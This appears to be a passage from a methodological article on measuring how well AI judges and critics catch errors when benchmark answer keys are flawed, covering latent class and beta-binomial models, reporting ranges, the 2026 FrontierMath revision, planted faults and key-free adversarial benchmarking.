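Hui and Walter discuss a simpler suggestion from earlier researchers, which is to measure a diagnostic test's false positives where the disease is rare and its missed cases where it is common. Similarly, a tester can measure a critic's false alarms on a strong solver's answers and how many errors it catches on a weak solver's. If 6% of keys are wrong and the weak solver is right only 20% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other options, a perfect critic would appear to catch 98.5% of the errors. With a strong solver that is right 95% of the time,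 it would appear to catch 46%. This method takes almost no extra work, but it measures error-catching on cruder mistakes than the ones that matter most.

These models need independent sources, which asking one judge several times does not supply. A standard latent class model counts ten identical verdicts as ten separate pieces of evidence, so it estimates that the judge rarely errs. Zhang and Martinez tested this on VerifyBench with seven judges, three prompts and two sets of questions, or 42 combinations. In all 42, the standard model underestimated the sum of the judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates, by a median of 31 points. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value computed from human labels.

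Their alternative, a beta-binomial model, gives each answer its own chance of approval and adds one parameter for how closely repeated verdicts agree. On the balanced questions, its intervals contained the false acceptance rate in 90% of cases, but they were about twelve times as wide. On the harder questions, they contained it in only 57% of cases. Most of the failures came from judges that approved wrong answers at least as often as right ones, a pattern the model cannot represent without labelled examples.

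When judges did better than chance, labeling a tenth of the items cut the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 12 percentage points to 3. The labels did not help identify which answers were right. If a judge approves the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, its verdicts look like those on a right answer.

| Method | Does it treat human labels as true? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
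| Independent-error formula | yes, the audit's labels, when estimating *e* | the evaluator's errors are unrelated to the false labels |
| Rogan–Gladen estimator | yes, in the calibration set | the judge's error rates carry over to new answers |
| Prediction-powered inference | yes, in the labelled sample | the sample is random |
| Dawid and Skene | no | observers err independently |
| Hui and Walter | no | the two tests err independently, at the same rates in both groups |
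| Beta-binomial model | not in the basic fit, but its published test does | the judge approves right answers more often than wrong ones |

Zhang and Martinez acknowledge the problem in the last row. They treated VerifyBench's human labels as ground truth without auditing them systematically, although some of the labels they inspected were hard to adjudicate. Some of the errors they attribute to models may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

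### What to report

Every correction depends on assumptions, so corrected scores should appear beside the raw scores, not replace them. The most useful pair of raw scores covers the full test and the items that passed the audit. A large gap between the two shows that the defects matter for this evaluator, and the full-test score can still be compared with older results.

An evaluator's accuracy is best reported as a range when some doubtful items remain unsettled. If 60 of 1,000 items are doubtful and an evaluator is right on 880 of the other 940, its accuracy is 88% if all 60 count against it and 94% if all 60 count in its favour. Zhang and Martinez made a similar check for the 5.8% of judgments that contained no readable verdict. A judge's total error changed by up to 6.1 points depending on whether they counted these judgments as approvals, counted them as rejections or dropped them.

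Bounds can overlap even when one evaluator is clearly better. If a second evaluator is right on 850 of the 940 settled items, its bounds are 85% and 91%, which overlap with the first evaluator's. But a doubtful item can change the gap between the two evaluators only if they gave different verdicts on it. If they differ on 20 of the 60 doubtful items, the first evaluator's lead of 30 items can't fall below 10. Researchers can make this comparison from stored verdicts, without consulting another expert.

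Tests should report errors caught and false alarms separately. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tested four models on finding planted flaws in the reasoning of climate-policy studies. For flaws stated in the text, as opposed to omissions, the small model Llama 3.1 8B caught 95% and GPT-4o caught 89%. The models differed substantially in how often they flagged versions without planted flaws, so a ranking by detection alone would mislead anyone acting on the flags.

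Researchers should also fix their rules for excluding items before they see any results. A rule might drop an item if two of three specialists reject its key without knowing any evaluator's verdict. Yang and Wang froze each set of problems before running the models on it. They called their classification of missed flaws exploratory because they chose its three classes only after seeing where their raters disagreed. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, recommends publishing a completed checklist as an appendix and explaining why any checklist item was skipped. A list of excluded questions, with the reason for each, would also help readers.

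### The FrontierMath revision

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted, shows why benchmark versions matter. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but held back updated scores until people had reviewed the flags.

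The corrected version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June, and by then the share of faulty problems had risen to 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the revision covered the main set (Tiers 1–3) and a smaller, harder set (Tier 4).

| | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch AI repaired about eleven problems for each one it removed, while Vendrow and colleagues removed about twelve for each one they relabelled. The difference is understandable, since research-level problems are harder to replace than school arithmetic questions. Even so, Epoch AI removed more than a third of the faulty problems in Tier 4, compared with 4% in the main set. The removals therefore fell mostly on the hardest problems, and scoring the tiers separately keeps this from making the whole test look easier.

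Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), reported similar rankings on the new version but higher scores for all models. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The faulty version was therefore nearly as useful for identifying the best solver, but it badly understated how much of this mathematics models could do.

A test of evaluators built on the old version could have been even less accurate. In the worst case, every faulty problem had one right answer but a different one in the key. If a solver answered 87% of all the problems correctly, then out of every 1,000 answers, about 365 right ones would have been marked wrong, along with the 130 real errors. A perfect critic would have flagged only the real errors, so it would have appeared to catch just 26% of errors.

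Epoch AI kept the first version available and published a dated list of changes, so researchers can tell which key an older score used. Only twelve problems are public. This keeps the other answers out of training data, but it also means outsiders can't check most of the corrections.

### Tests that depend less on a key

FrontierMath is scored automatically. The solver submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer checks the result. This made the grading consistent but could not reveal errors in the stored answers. A stronger check tests the answer against the problem itself. If the task is to find two factors of a large number, for example, the computer can multiply the submitted factors and needs no stored answer. The main weakness is that few science questions come in this form. A checking program that encodes the question wrongly will also consistently accept wrong answers.

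Planting faults is another way to get reliable labels. Researchers verify an answer or a problem, change one thing that makes it wrong, and ask the evaluator to judge both versions. Because they introduced the fault themselves, they already know the label for the altered version. The original still needs careful checking. Yang and Wang solved each sound problem by two independent methods and required every graded answer to agree to within one part in a million. For three of their five families of harder problems, they also confirmed the planted flaws with separate engineering software.

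But planted faults may not resemble natural ones. Researchers tend to plant errors that are easy to describe and verify, while a strong solver's errors may involve a plausible assumption that nobody thought to question. A carelessly planted fault can also leave the altered version defensible, as happened in the RM-Bench chat pairs. High scores on planted faults are therefore better evidence that an evaluator can catch known kinds of error than that it will find new ones.

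*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses no answer key. It counts an answer as correct if no critic can convincingly show an error in it. One model writes a question and answers it. Every other model may challenge that answer or argue that the question is ill-posed, and a single upheld objection removes the question. Otherwise, the other models answer the question, and its writer can accept each answer or object to it.

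An objection has to point to something specific, such as a counterexample or a false step. The two models may debate it for up to five turns each, and then a panel of other models votes. A unanimous vote is final. Otherwise, people decide whether the alleged error is real, which they can do without solving the problem themselves. Objections that a question is ill-posed also need evidence, such as two incompatible readings. If one succeeds, the question is dropped and neither side gains a point. This removes the reward for writing impossible questions, although a model that is about to lose can still benefit from arguing that the question was at fault.

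The researchers ran the system with eight models on 352 mathematics questions, which took about 90 hours of human work. Its ranking of solvers correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with results from three mathematics competitions. Replacing the human adjudicators with models, even ones as weak as GPT-3.5, hardly changed the ranking.

Some wrong answers still went undetected. Marro and colleagues took answers that nobody had proved wrong and compared pairs that answered the same question. A model found 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) to be incompatible, so at least one answer in each must be false. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that involved GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. The low rate for leading models is encouraging, but this comparison would miss any mistake that both models made.

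In this system, whether an answer counts as correct depends on the critics available at the time. The system also relies on errors that someone can point to in a short passage, so it suits a missing case in a proof better than a dispute over what snakeflies eat. Adjudication shows what share of a critic's objections are valid, but adjudicators never see an error that no critic noticed. Marro and colleagues considered scoring critics separately from question writers but gave up the idea, because an answer may survive when the question was easy or when the critic missed the error.
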